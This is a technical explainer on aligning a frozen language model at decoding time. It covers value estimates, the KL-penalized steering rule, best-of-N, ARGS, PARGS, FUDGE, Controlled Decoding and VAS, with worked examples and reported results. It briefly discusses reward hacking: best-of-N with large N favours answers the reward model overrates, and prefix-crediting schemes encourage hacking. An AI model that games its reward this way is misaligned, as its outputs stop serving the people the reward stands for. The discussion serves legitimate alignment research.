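# Aligning a frozen language model during decoding by estimating the value of each token

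## Text generation as a decision problem with one reward at the end

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Guided decoding is a family of methods that change which tokens the model produces while leaving its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, frozen. At each step, an auxiliary model or a batch of trial continuations is used to estimate how well the finished answer will score if a particular token comes next. The decoder then shifts probability toward the tokens with higher estimates. The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions to earn a later reward, and most of the founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024.

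### Sampling, reward models and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The decoder draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

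Probable text can still be unhelpful or unsafe, so developers measure quality separately, usually with a reward model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a network to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. Under this rule, known as the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. The labelers on that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a well-fitted reward model approximates a fairly noisy judgment.

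The standard way to use a reward model is to fine-tune the language model to score highly on it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the language model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that tokens with better-than-expected results become more likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) simplified this by removing the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs with a classification loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Both methods aim to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

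### Reasons to leave the weights alone

The most common reason to keep the language model frozen is the compute that fine-tuning requires. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, identify sending gradients back through the entire network as the main computational burden of methods like PPO and DPO. In their experiments, a value model with 1 billion parameters steered a language model with 70 billion. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a group with the hardware to tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters often cannot tune one of 70 billion.

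Limited access is another reason to keep the model frozen. Companies offer many of their strongest models only through an API, which returns outputs but keeps the weights private. The method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) needs only the model's output probabilities, and it taught GPT-3.5 new tool-use skills without access to the weights. Token-level methods can't work through an API that returns only text, because they need probabilities to reweight.

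Rewards can also vary from user to user. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that PPO and DPO need a new training run for each balance of, say, helpfulness against length, whereas a decoder can add two value estimates together in any proportion. Work on personal preferences builds on this flexibility. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) includes among its examples Amulet, which adapts each token's distribution to one user's preferences at the time of use, without training.

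In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward-based methods, Wu (2025) concludes that training-free strategies are most useful where fine-tuning is infeasible or expensive. A developer who owns the weights, has the hardware and serves one fixed reward to millions of users has less to gain from them, because fine-tuning is a large one-time expense, while guided decoding adds an expense to every answer.

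### States, actions and a single reward

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what state follows, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines this process for text generation.

- The state s is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens of the answer so far.
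- The action a is the next token.
- The transition appends a to s. The result, written s⊕a, involves no chance.
- The reward is zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which earns r, the reward model's score for the finished answer.

A policy π is a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens, and the frozen model is the policy π0. The reward comes only at the end of the answer, so reinforcement-learning researchers call it sparse. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q* that in ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model scores the whole answer as a single choice, but PPO optimizes it token by token. Guided decoding has the same mismatch, because it must choose individual tokens using a score that exists only for whole answers.

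Two quantities bridge the gap by carrying the final score back to earlier points in the text. The value of a prefix is the reward to expect at the end if policy π writes everything from there on:

V(s) = E[ r(finished answer) | the text so far is s, and π continues ]

The Q-value fixes one more token before π takes over:

Q(s,a) = E[ r(finished answer) | the text so far is s, a comes next, and π continues ]

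V(s) is thus the average of the Q-values at s, weighted by the probabilities that π gives to each token.

In most reinforcement-learning problems an action can lead to several different states. A robot that pushes a box may find that it slides, tips or stays put, and the Q-value of the push must average over those outcomes. For text there is only one outcome, s⊕a, and a token in mid-answer earns nothing by itself. All the reward that Q(s,a) counts therefore lies beyond s⊕a, which gives

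Q(s,a) = V(s⊕a).

The identity also covers the end-of-sequence token, provided that the value of a finished answer is its score. Han and colleagues rely on the identity because vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, and standard methods of learning Q-values work poorly with so many actions. A value network takes a piece of text as input and outputs one number, however large the vocabulary, but it must process each candidate extension separately.

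### The steering rule

With Q-values in hand, a decoder could always take the token with the highest one. That would throw away most of what the frozen model's probabilities encode about fluent and relevant text, and it would put complete trust in a reward model that is only an approximation. So researchers add a penalty for moving away from the frozen model and measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a prefix s,

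KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ln[ π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it becomes large when π favors tokens to which π0 gives little probability. Adding up the per-token divergences along an answer, and averaging over the answers that π produces, gives the divergence between the two policies over whole answers, which is the figure that most experiments report. The KL weight η sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. At each prefix the decoder then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

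Σ_a π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − η · KL(π‖π0).

The appendix to the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues solves this problem for complete answers, and the argument carries over to single tokens with Q in place of r. Both terms are averages under π, so they combine into one sum:

−η · Σ_a π(a|s) · ln[ π(a|s) / ( π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the products π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/η) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z(s), turns them into a proper distribution; call it π′. The objective becomes

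η · ln Z(s) − η · KL(π‖π′).

The choice of π has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π and π′ are identical, so the best choice is π′ itself:

π′(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s).

In words, the new probability of a token is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its Q-value over η.

For example, a prefix might have two possible next tokens. The frozen model gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, their Q-values are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 0.5. The exponential factors are exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49 and exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95. Multiplying these by the old probabilities gives 1.04 and 1.49. Dividing by their sum, 2.53, gives new probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.59. The second token is now more likely than the first, but the first still has a substantial probability.

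The rule shifts no more probability to the second token because the added KL penalty would outweigh the added reward. Expected reward rises from 0.38 to 0.55, and the KL divergence of about 0.18 gives a penalty of 0.09 at this η, for a net of 0.46. Always choosing the second token would raise expected reward to 0.80, but the divergence of 1.20 would give a penalty of 0.60, and the net of 0.20 is lower than the frozen model's 0.38. A smaller η reduces the penalty and allows a larger shift. At η = 0.1 the rule gives the second token a probability above 99%, while at η = 5 that probability barely changes, reaching 33%.

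Halving η has the same effect as doubling every Q-value, so a reported η means little without the scale of the reward. Notation also varies between papers. The β in the DPO paper is η here, but the β of Han and colleagues and the λ of Mudgal and colleagues are both 1/η, so larger values of these mean stronger steering.

The rule has hardly changed since. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same exponential form as the general template for token-level methods, and notes that these methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score in the exponent.

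### Why the Q-value is hard to obtain

An answer gets a score only when it is complete. If a 200-token answer scores poorly, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the trouble began at token 12 or token 180. Computing an exact Q-value would require the score and probability of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens.

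Sampling rollouts is the obvious way to estimate the Q-value. A rollout is a continuation that a policy generates from the current prefix to the end of the answer, so that the reward model can score it. The average score of many rollouts approaches the Q-value, but a few rollouts give a noisy estimate, and each candidate token needs its own set. With ten candidates and eight rollouts each, choosing one token requires eighty complete answers. The alternatives also have drawbacks. According to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), scoring a partial answer with a reward model meant for complete ones gives noisy signals, and looking several tokens ahead takes a lot of computation and has high variance.

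Fine-tuning can partly avoid this difficulty. Han and Hu describe learning a value function over prefixes as hard, and show how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, does without one. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. This crude credit can work for training because errors average out over many answers. But a decoder has to choose the next token of a single answer, so it needs numbers it can use to compare the candidates at that step.

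A Q-value is the expected reward if a particular policy finishes the answer, and published methods use four different policies.

- The frozen model. Mudgal and colleagues and Han and colleagues estimate the reward to expect if π0 writes the rest unaided.
- A model that someone has already aligned. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, let such a model write the continuations.
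- The unrestricted best policy, which earns the highest possible reward however far it strays from π0. No one has this policy to sample from, and Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as the target to approximate.
- The best policy under a KL penalty. Its Q-value, the soft optimal Q-value, subtracts the cost of later departures from π0, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it is the right one for the KL-penalized problem over whole answers.

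The choice of continuation policy can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose that after token A the frozen model writes an answer with reward 1 with probability 0.1 and an answer with reward 0 otherwise, while token B always leads to a reward of 0.3. If the frozen model continues, A has a value of 0.1 and ranks below B. If an aligned model continues and produces the good answer 60% of the time, A has a value of 0.6 and ranks above B. The unrestricted best policy always produces the good answer, so A has a value of 1. Under a KL penalty with η = 0.5, the best continuation produces the good answer about 45% of the time and incurs a penalty of about 0.20, so A has a value of roughly 0.25, slightly below B.

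### Best-of-N as the yardstick

Best-of-N does not estimate token values. It samples N complete answers from the frozen model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. It needs no access to weights or even token probabilities, and it applies the reward model only to the kind of text that model was trained on. Its drawback is the compute needed to generate N answers when the user sees only one.

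Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove two upper bounds for best-of-N in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Its KL divergence from the frozen model is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, and its win rate against a single answer from the frozen model, as scored by the reward model, is at most N/(N+1). The win-rate bound holds because each of N+1 independent answers is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. For N = 4, the bounds are a divergence of 0.64 and a win rate of 80%. For N = 128, they are 3.86 and just over 99%.

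Those figures are why papers on guided decoding keep returning to best-of-N. It increases reward a great deal with little drift, and Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it did better on that trade-off than reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The usual comparison plots reward or win rate against KL divergence, and a method does well if its curve lies above that of best-of-N. Many earlier papers treated the formula for the divergence as exact, but it is only an upper bound, and it is loose when the model has few plausible answers. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Plots that rely on the formula can therefore overstate the drift of best-of-N and make other methods look better by comparison. The error is small when N is modest and no single answer is likely, as with long, open-ended answers.

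N also needs tuning. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate when the reward model's rankings of typical pairs of answers nearly match the true preference. When N is too large, best-of-N favors answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. A method that beats best-of-N at one arbitrary N may therefore not beat it at a well-chosen N.

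## ARGS: scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

The simplest stand-in for the Q-value is an existing reward model's score for the unfinished text, which requires no rollouts or new training. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), short for alignment as reward-guided search, builds a decoder on this idea.

At each step, ARGS takes the k tokens with the highest probability under the frozen model, appends each one to the text, and runs the reward model on each of the k extended texts. A candidate token then has the score

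ln π0(a|s) + w · r(s⊕a),

where the user sets the weight w. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest score, and a stochastic version samples among the k candidates. The exponential of the score is π0(a|s)·exp(w·r(s⊕a)), so ARGS is the steering rule with r(s⊕a) in place of Q(s,a) and w in place of 1/η. At w = 1.5, the setting for the main experiments, a one-point advantage in reward outweighs a probability ratio of up to about 4.5. The method depends on whether the reward model can rank texts that are identical except for their last token.

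### Reported gains

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS mainly on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained the reward model on the same dataset, and it gave the preferred answer the higher score in 74.58% of validation pairs. With k = 10, ARGS raised the average reward on test prompts from 5.73 under ordinary greedy decoding to 6.87. Because the zero point of these scores is arbitrary, the difference of 1.14 points is more informative than the 19.56% gain the paper reports. The Bradley–Terry rule predicts that an answer scoring 1.14 points higher than another wins about 76% of comparisons.

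The same reward model guided decoding and scored the results, so the measured reward could rise even where ARGS exploited the model's mistakes. A comparison judged by GPT-4 avoids this problem. On 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time against greedy decoding, but only 54.33% against ordinary sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. Because these figures include ties, ARGS lost about 46% of the time in the second comparison and may have lost more often than it won.

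Average reward rose with the steering weight w and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favors short-term reward over the quality of the whole answer. One of their samples, generated at w = 1.5, may show this problem. Asked about winter gloves, the steered model wrote seven sentences in a row beginning "They are also" and called the gloves durable three times.

The paper also compares ARGS with fine-tuning, using the small OPT-1.3B model and a different preference dataset. ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. But these baselines look weak. The DPO model scored 0.096 on a diversity measure that falls when phrases repeat, while greedy decoding from the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 0.619 on a different dataset.

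ARGS has had smaller effects on newer models. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it raised average reward from 2.61 to 2.72 and won or tied 52.67% of comparisons with the unsteered model, as judged by GPT-4. ARGS remains a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes it with k = 25 and weights of 0.5 or 1.

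### Reward-Augmented Decoding: a small model trained on every prefix

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used almost the same decoding rule, but they trained a reward model specifically to score unfinished text. They started from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and replaced its next-token output with a single number. Each training text carried a label r̂ between 0 and 1 for an attribute such as toxicity. For a text of l tokens, the loss is

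Σ_t t · (r_t − r̂)² / (l(l+1)/2),

where r_t is the model's prediction after token t. In a text of four tokens, the squared errors have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every prefix counts, and later ones count more because they contain more evidence about the label.

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, so the trained score of a prefix approximates the average label of the training texts that begin with it. The score is therefore a kind of value estimate, with the people who wrote the training texts in place of the continuation policy.

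The reward model is also unidirectional, so its internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Appending a token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the decoder can store and reuse them. Scoring k candidates at each of m steps then requires the reward model to process about km tokens instead of km². Deng and Raffel estimate that steering the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA this way adds about 3% to the computation needed for generation. For GPT-2 Large, which is much closer in size to the reward model, steered generation takes 3.4 times as much computation as unsteered generation.

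In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Large generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, and a classifier separate from the steering model, the Perspective API, scored their toxicity. With k = 20 and a steering weight of 100, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.7% to 0.5%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose only from 11.3 to 13.7. At the same weight, the share for LLaMA 65B fell less, from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suggest that GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens differently and that this distorts the scores.

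Unfinished text is easier to score for toxicity than for helpfulness. An insult is visible as soon as the model writes it, but an answer's helpfulness may depend on a paragraph that comes later.

### Why whole-answer training leaves partial scores open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that nothing in the training of an ordinary reward model determines its scores for unfinished answers. For each pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is

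−ln σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Both texts in this formula are complete. By Theorem 1 in their paper, a reward model can minimize the loss and still assign any value to a partial answer.

In the proof, the score of a text is the sum of rewards for its tokens. Training constrains the totals for whole answers, but the same total can be divided among the tokens in many ways. If a three-token answer has a score of 6, its tokens might contribute 2, 2 and 2, or 6, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 6. The partial score after two tokens would then be 4, 6 or 0, and the training data doesn't determine which.

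Rashid and colleagues use the last pattern as their extreme case, in which every prefix scores zero and the entire reward arrives with the final token. Until that token, each candidate's probability is multiplied by exp(w·0) = 1, so the decoder samples from the frozen model as if there were no reward model. The steering rule needs a forecast of the sparse reward, but ARGS uses the sparse reward itself.

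Steering affects only the last token. Suppose that the frozen model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.2, that the finished answer would score 2, and that w = 1. The end token's weight becomes 0.2·exp(2) ≈ 1.48, against 0.8 for all the other tokens together, so the probability of stopping rises to 65%. If the finished answer would score −2, the probability falls to about 3%. The reward thus affects when the answer stops but not what it contains. Even this effect is arbitrary, because adding four points to every whole-answer score would turn the second case into the first without changing any of the predicted preferences.

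The theorem describes what the loss permits, not how trained networks behave. A reward model applies the same weights to partial and complete text, so what it learns from one may carry over to the other. (Rashid and colleagues also direct the objection at Deng and Raffel, but it does not apply there because Deng and Raffel's loss includes every prefix.) Evidence on how well real reward models score partial answers is mixed.

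Rashid and colleagues asked two people to choose the more promising summary from pairs of human-written summaries, some complete and some cut short. A whole-answer reward model matched their choices on 80% of complete pairs, but on 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, where guessing would give 50%. However, the test had only ten pairs at each length, before the researchers removed ties. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports a similar problem with Llama3-8B, where scores fluctuated from sentence to sentence and an answer with a low partial score could still finish with a high one.

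Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about text cut at natural boundaries. They end a segment where the frozen model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase or idea. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model judged such segments almost as accurately as complete answers, and its scores for the two correlated strongly. In a test on 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also finds a correlation between partial and final scores, which rises as the model generates more blocks.

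These results support scoring by phrase or block more than they support ARGS, which scores the text after every token, usually in the middle of a phrase. A correlation across prompts can also arise because some prompts lead to better answers than others, while ARGS has to rank ten continuations of the same prefix.

### PARGS: letting prefixes inherit the label

Rashid and colleagues propose to train the reward model on partial answers directly. Their method, PARGS (partial alignment as reward-guided sampling), uses an ordinary preference dataset and assumes that if one answer beats another, each prefix of the first also beats the prefix of the same length from the second. For every length i there is a separate Bradley–Terry loss:

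L_i = −E[ ln σ( r(first i tokens of winner) − r(first i tokens of loser) ) ].

If the answers differ in length, the researchers pad the shorter one. Training on every prefix would take a lot of compute, so they use a random subset. Much like the stochastic version of ARGS, the decoder then samples from the top k tokens using the new scores.

Lemma 2 shows that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, σ(r(p) − r(q)) equals the probability that an answer beginning with p beats an answer beginning with q in the preference data. If answers beginning with p win 60% of their comparisons with answers beginning with q, then p scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than q. The proof uses the fact that minimizing this loss also minimizes the KL divergence between the observed and predicted preference probabilities.

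The lemma needs one more condition because a single score per prefix cannot represent every pattern of preferences. If p is usually preferred to q, q to a third prefix r, and r to p, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

A PARGS score also differs from a Q-value as defined earlier. It measures the log odds of winning instead of an expected reward, and it is based on continuations from the preference dataset, which might be quite different from how the frozen model would finish the same prefixes.

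### The price: a ratio of two policies

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty, the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), aims for a policy that gives each whole answer a probability proportional to π0·exp(w·r). One can define such a policy for prefixes of any fixed length as well. Theorem 3 of Rashid and colleagues shows that PARGS chooses token i with a probability proportional to

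π_i(first i tokens) / π_{i−1}(first i−1 tokens),

where π_i and π_{i−1} are the RLHF policies for those two lengths. If both came from one policy, the ratio would be the ordinary conditional probability of the next token. But they are different policies, and they can disagree about the same opening.

A two-token example shows the disagreement. Suppose the frozen model chooses A or B as the first token with equal probability. Both have a partial score of 0, and w = 1. After A, two equally likely second tokens lead to scores of 2 and 0. After B, both possible second tokens lead to a score of 1. PARGS starts with A half the time because the first-token scores are equal. The RLHF policy for two-token answers starts with A about 61% of the time because it gives extra weight to the answer that scores 2. For PARGS to match it, A's partial score would have to exceed B's by 0.43, the difference between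 their soft optimal Q-values.

Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch as a necessary trade-off. Exact next-token probabilities for the whole-answer policy would require a sum over all possible completions, which is as impractical as computing an exact Q-value. They also argue that no prefix length is better than another for defining the right policy. That argument is less convincing, since people read and judge complete answers, and PPO and DPO are designed to approximate the whole-answer policy.

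### Translation and the amount of partial data

The translation experiment uses Gemma-2B, a small Google model, as both the frozen model and the starting point for the reward model. The preference pairs come from post-editing, in which a person corrects a translation, and the corrected version is treated as the preferred one. On English-to-German text, greedy decoding scored 31.7 ± 3.6 on BLEU, a measure of word-sequence overlap with a reference translation. ARGS scored 29.4 ± 3.4, and the greedy version of PARGS scored 33.2 ± 3.5.

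The order matches the theory's prediction, but the differences of 2.3 and 1.5 points are smaller than one standard error. Post-editing also suits inherited labels unusually well. The original and edited translations often match up to the first correction, so their shared prefixes give no misleading signal, and the labels begin to matter where an editor found a fault.

Another experiment varied the number of partial pairs used to train the reward model for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-2 Large as the frozen model. The number of partial pairs is given as a multiple of the number of complete pairs in the dataset.

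| Partial pairs | Average reward (± standard error) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.64 ± 0.22 | 1 hour |
| 1.5× | 2.32 ± 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 2× | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 2 hours |
| 3× | 2.23 ± 0.20 | 3 hours |

Beyond 1.5×, the differences are within the noise. A modest sample of prefixes is apparently enough, which matters because the number of possible training pairs grows with answer length. At 1×, however, PARGS did little better than ARGS's 1.57 on the same task, so its advantage on this task depended on having more than the minimum amount of partial data.

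### Good openings with bad endings

Inherited labels mark every part of a losing answer as losing. If an answer explains a problem well for five sentences and then gives dangerous advice in the sixth, PARGS trains the reward model to give the good explanation a lower score too. This could average out with enough data, because the same opening would also appear in winning answers, but long openings rarely recur in a preference dataset, so the model has to generalize from similar ones.

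The lead researchers behind PARGS later criticized the assumption in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They construct a dataset in which the best answer shares its opening with two poor ones. A mediocre answer with a different opening loses to the best answer but beats both poor ones. The shared opening therefore wins only one of its three comparisons, and PARGS scores it ln 2 ≈ 0.69 below the mediocre answer's opening. At w = 1, this halves the odds of choosing the shared opening over the mediocre answer's, although only the shared opening can lead to the best answer. In the same paper's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, PARGS beat ARGS in summarization by just 0.10 points, well within the standard errors.

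Xie and colleagues measured how often inherited labels match direct judgments of partial text, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges. On HH-RLHF, the labels matched less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Ordinary reward models matched the inherited labels only 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a defect in the reward models, but some of the mismatch must come from the labels, because five tokens often contain no clue about which answer will turn out better.

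The remedy keeps a pair of prefixes only if a reference reward model, trained on complete answers, agrees with the inherited label. It also gives more weight to pairs whose reference scores are further apart. A two-point gap gets a weight of about 2.7, while a negligible one gets about 1.4. With this training, the average reward of ARGS on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2.72 to 2.85, and its rate of wins and ties rose from 52.67% to 55.33%. The filter is awkward in light of Theorem 1 because it relies on a whole-answer reward model to judge partial text.

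In step-by-step reasoning, researchers can sometimes locate the point where an answer goes wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a separate model to find the first incorrect step and treats everything before it as correct, even if the final answer is wrong. This scores good openings more fairly, but crediting the whole correct prefix can encourage reward hacking. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, crediting a shortened version of the prefix reduced both the hacking and the number of steps in the model's answers. Open-ended conversations seldom have a clear first incorrect step.

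*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, and estimates it from sampled continuations. By that standard, a low score for a good opening is fair if bad endings usually follow it. The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues trains each prefix's score to match the score of its best possible completion. This avoids penalizing the path to the best answer, but it can favor an opening whose one excellent ending the frozen model would almost never write. The one-in-three score in their example is therefore unfair only if the decoder can find the good ending more often than the dataset's writers did, and the preference data contain no information about whether it can.

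## Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling: learning the frozen model's expected reward

Preference data record which answers people liked, but not how a particular language model would complete a given prefix. To account for the model's own completions, a developer can sample answers from the frozen model, score them with the reward model, and train a network to predict the final score from any prefix. Mudgal and colleagues, who call this approach Controlled Decoding (CD), and Han and colleagues, who call it Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), developed it independently. In both methods, the network estimates V(s), the expected final reward if π0 completes prefix s, and the decoder uses V(s⊕a) as the Q-value of token a in the steering rule.

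In practice, however, the steered model writes the rest. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, explains why the estimate is useful anyway. According to the lemma, which Han and colleagues use in their derivation, the expected reward of any policy π exceeds that of π0 by

E_π[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) ) ],

where Q and V both assume that π0 continues. Each term is the advantage of one token, meaning how much better it is than π0's average choice at that point. The steering rule moves probability toward tokens with higher Q-values, so the expected advantage is never negative at any prefix. If the values are exact, steering therefore cannot lower the expected reward, although Zhou and colleagues show that it can miss the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence over whole answers.

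### FUDGE: predicting an attribute before it appears

Both methods build on Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, who wanted text with a particular attribute, such as a formal style. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next token, given that the finished text will have the attribute, is proportional to

π0(a|s) · P(attribute | s⊕a).

The frozen model supplies the first factor. For the second, Yang and Klein trained a small classifier on prefixes, labeling each prefix by whether the complete text had the attribute. The decoder multiplies the two probabilities for each of the 200 most likely tokens.

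Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, it can favor words that only lead up to it. In one example, the model had to end a ten-syllable line with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty" before "clear" instead of writing "clear" immediately, which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

FUDGE's rule differs slightly from the steering rule. If the attribute has a probability of 0.2 after one token and 0.8 after another, FUDGE multiplies the odds in favor of the second token by 4. If the attribute counts as a reward of 1, the two values are also 0.2 and 0.8, but the steering rule at η = 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3. FUDGE also excludes any token that makes the attribute impossible, while the steering rule only makes such a token less likely.

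Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on GPT2-Medium, a model with a few hundred million parameters. Given the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line that had the right meter, rhymed and ended the sentence. The frozen model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. The constraint made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 44 to 71. On an easier task, staying on a topic such as science or politics, human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 16% for the frozen model, and also rated them slightly more fluent.

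### Three ways to learn the value

A reward model's scores are on an open-ended scale, so CD and VAS replace the classifier with a network that predicts the expected score. The two methods differ in the target they train the network to match at each prefix.

**CD-FUDGE** uses the final reward itself. The researchers sample an answer from π0, score it, and train the network V_θ to predict that score from every prefix of the answer, with the loss

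½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − r )².

One sampled ending is a poor guide to the average ending, but the errors cancel. For any prefix, the expected squared error is

E[ (V_θ(s) − r)² ] = (V_θ(s) − V(s))² + Var(r|s).

The variance term does not depend on the network, so on average each training step has the same effect as training on the true value V(s). Mudgal and colleagues prove this and show that, under some regularity conditions, training converges to the right answer. The proof requires the endings to be sampled from π0. If people wrote them, as in the training data for Reward-Augmented Decoding, the network learns the average reward of human endings instead.

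**CD-Q** uses the network's own estimates one token later. The true value satisfies a Bellman equation, which states that the value of an unfinished text is the average value of its one-token extensions:

V(s) = Σ_a π0(a|s) · V(s⊕a).

CD-Q computes the right-hand side with the current network and uses the result as the target for s. For a finished answer, the target is the reward. The training answers can come from any source, such as people or another model, because the equation averages over π0's next-token distribution regardless of which token comes next in the answer. Computing this average requires π0's next-token probabilities at every prefix.

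**VAS** uses TD(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning method that mixes the final reward with the network's estimates at later points in the same sampled answer. For a prefix with m tokens left to write, the target is

(1−λ) · Σ_{n=1}^{m−1} λ^{n−1} · V_θ(s_{t+n}) + λ^{m−1} · r.

This λ is unrelated to the λ that Mudgal and colleagues use for 1/η. At λ = 1 the target is the actual reward alone, which gives CD-FUDGE, and at λ = 0 it is the estimate for the next prefix. Han and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.95. The actual reward then makes up 63% of the target ten tokens before the end, but only 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end. The network's estimates for later prefixes make up the rest.

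The VAS network is separate from π0, so training it requires only sampled answers and their scores. Han and colleagues also see an advantage over PPO, which trains a value network while the language model is still changing. The values that PPO's network must estimate therefore keep changing too, and its errors affect the language model's training. VAS avoids both problems because it keeps the language model frozen.

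| Procedure | Target for a prefix | Training answers | Needs π0's probabilities in training? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | Final reward | Sampled from π0 | No | Variance |
| CD-Q | Average estimate over all next tokens | Any scored answers | Yes | Bias |
| VAS | Mix of later estimates and final reward | Sampled from π0 | No | Some of each, depending on λ |

The earlier example of the steering rule illustrates the last column. Two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.2 and 0.8, so the prefix before them has a value of 0.38. If every reward is either 0 or 1, CD-FUDGE trains on a target of 1 in 38% of samples and 0 in the rest, so it needs many samples to estimate the average. CD-Q's target is always 0.38 if its estimates for the two extensions are right. If it estimates the second at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the target is always 0.29, and more samples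 of this prefix don't help until that estimate improves.

It's unclear from these experiments which type of error does more damage. When Mudgal and colleagues used both CD networks to predict the length of finished answers, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, but the two networks were equally accurate at predicting human preferences between answers. Han and colleagues found that replacing TD(λ) with TD(0), which relies most on the network's own estimates, made VAS only slightly worse.

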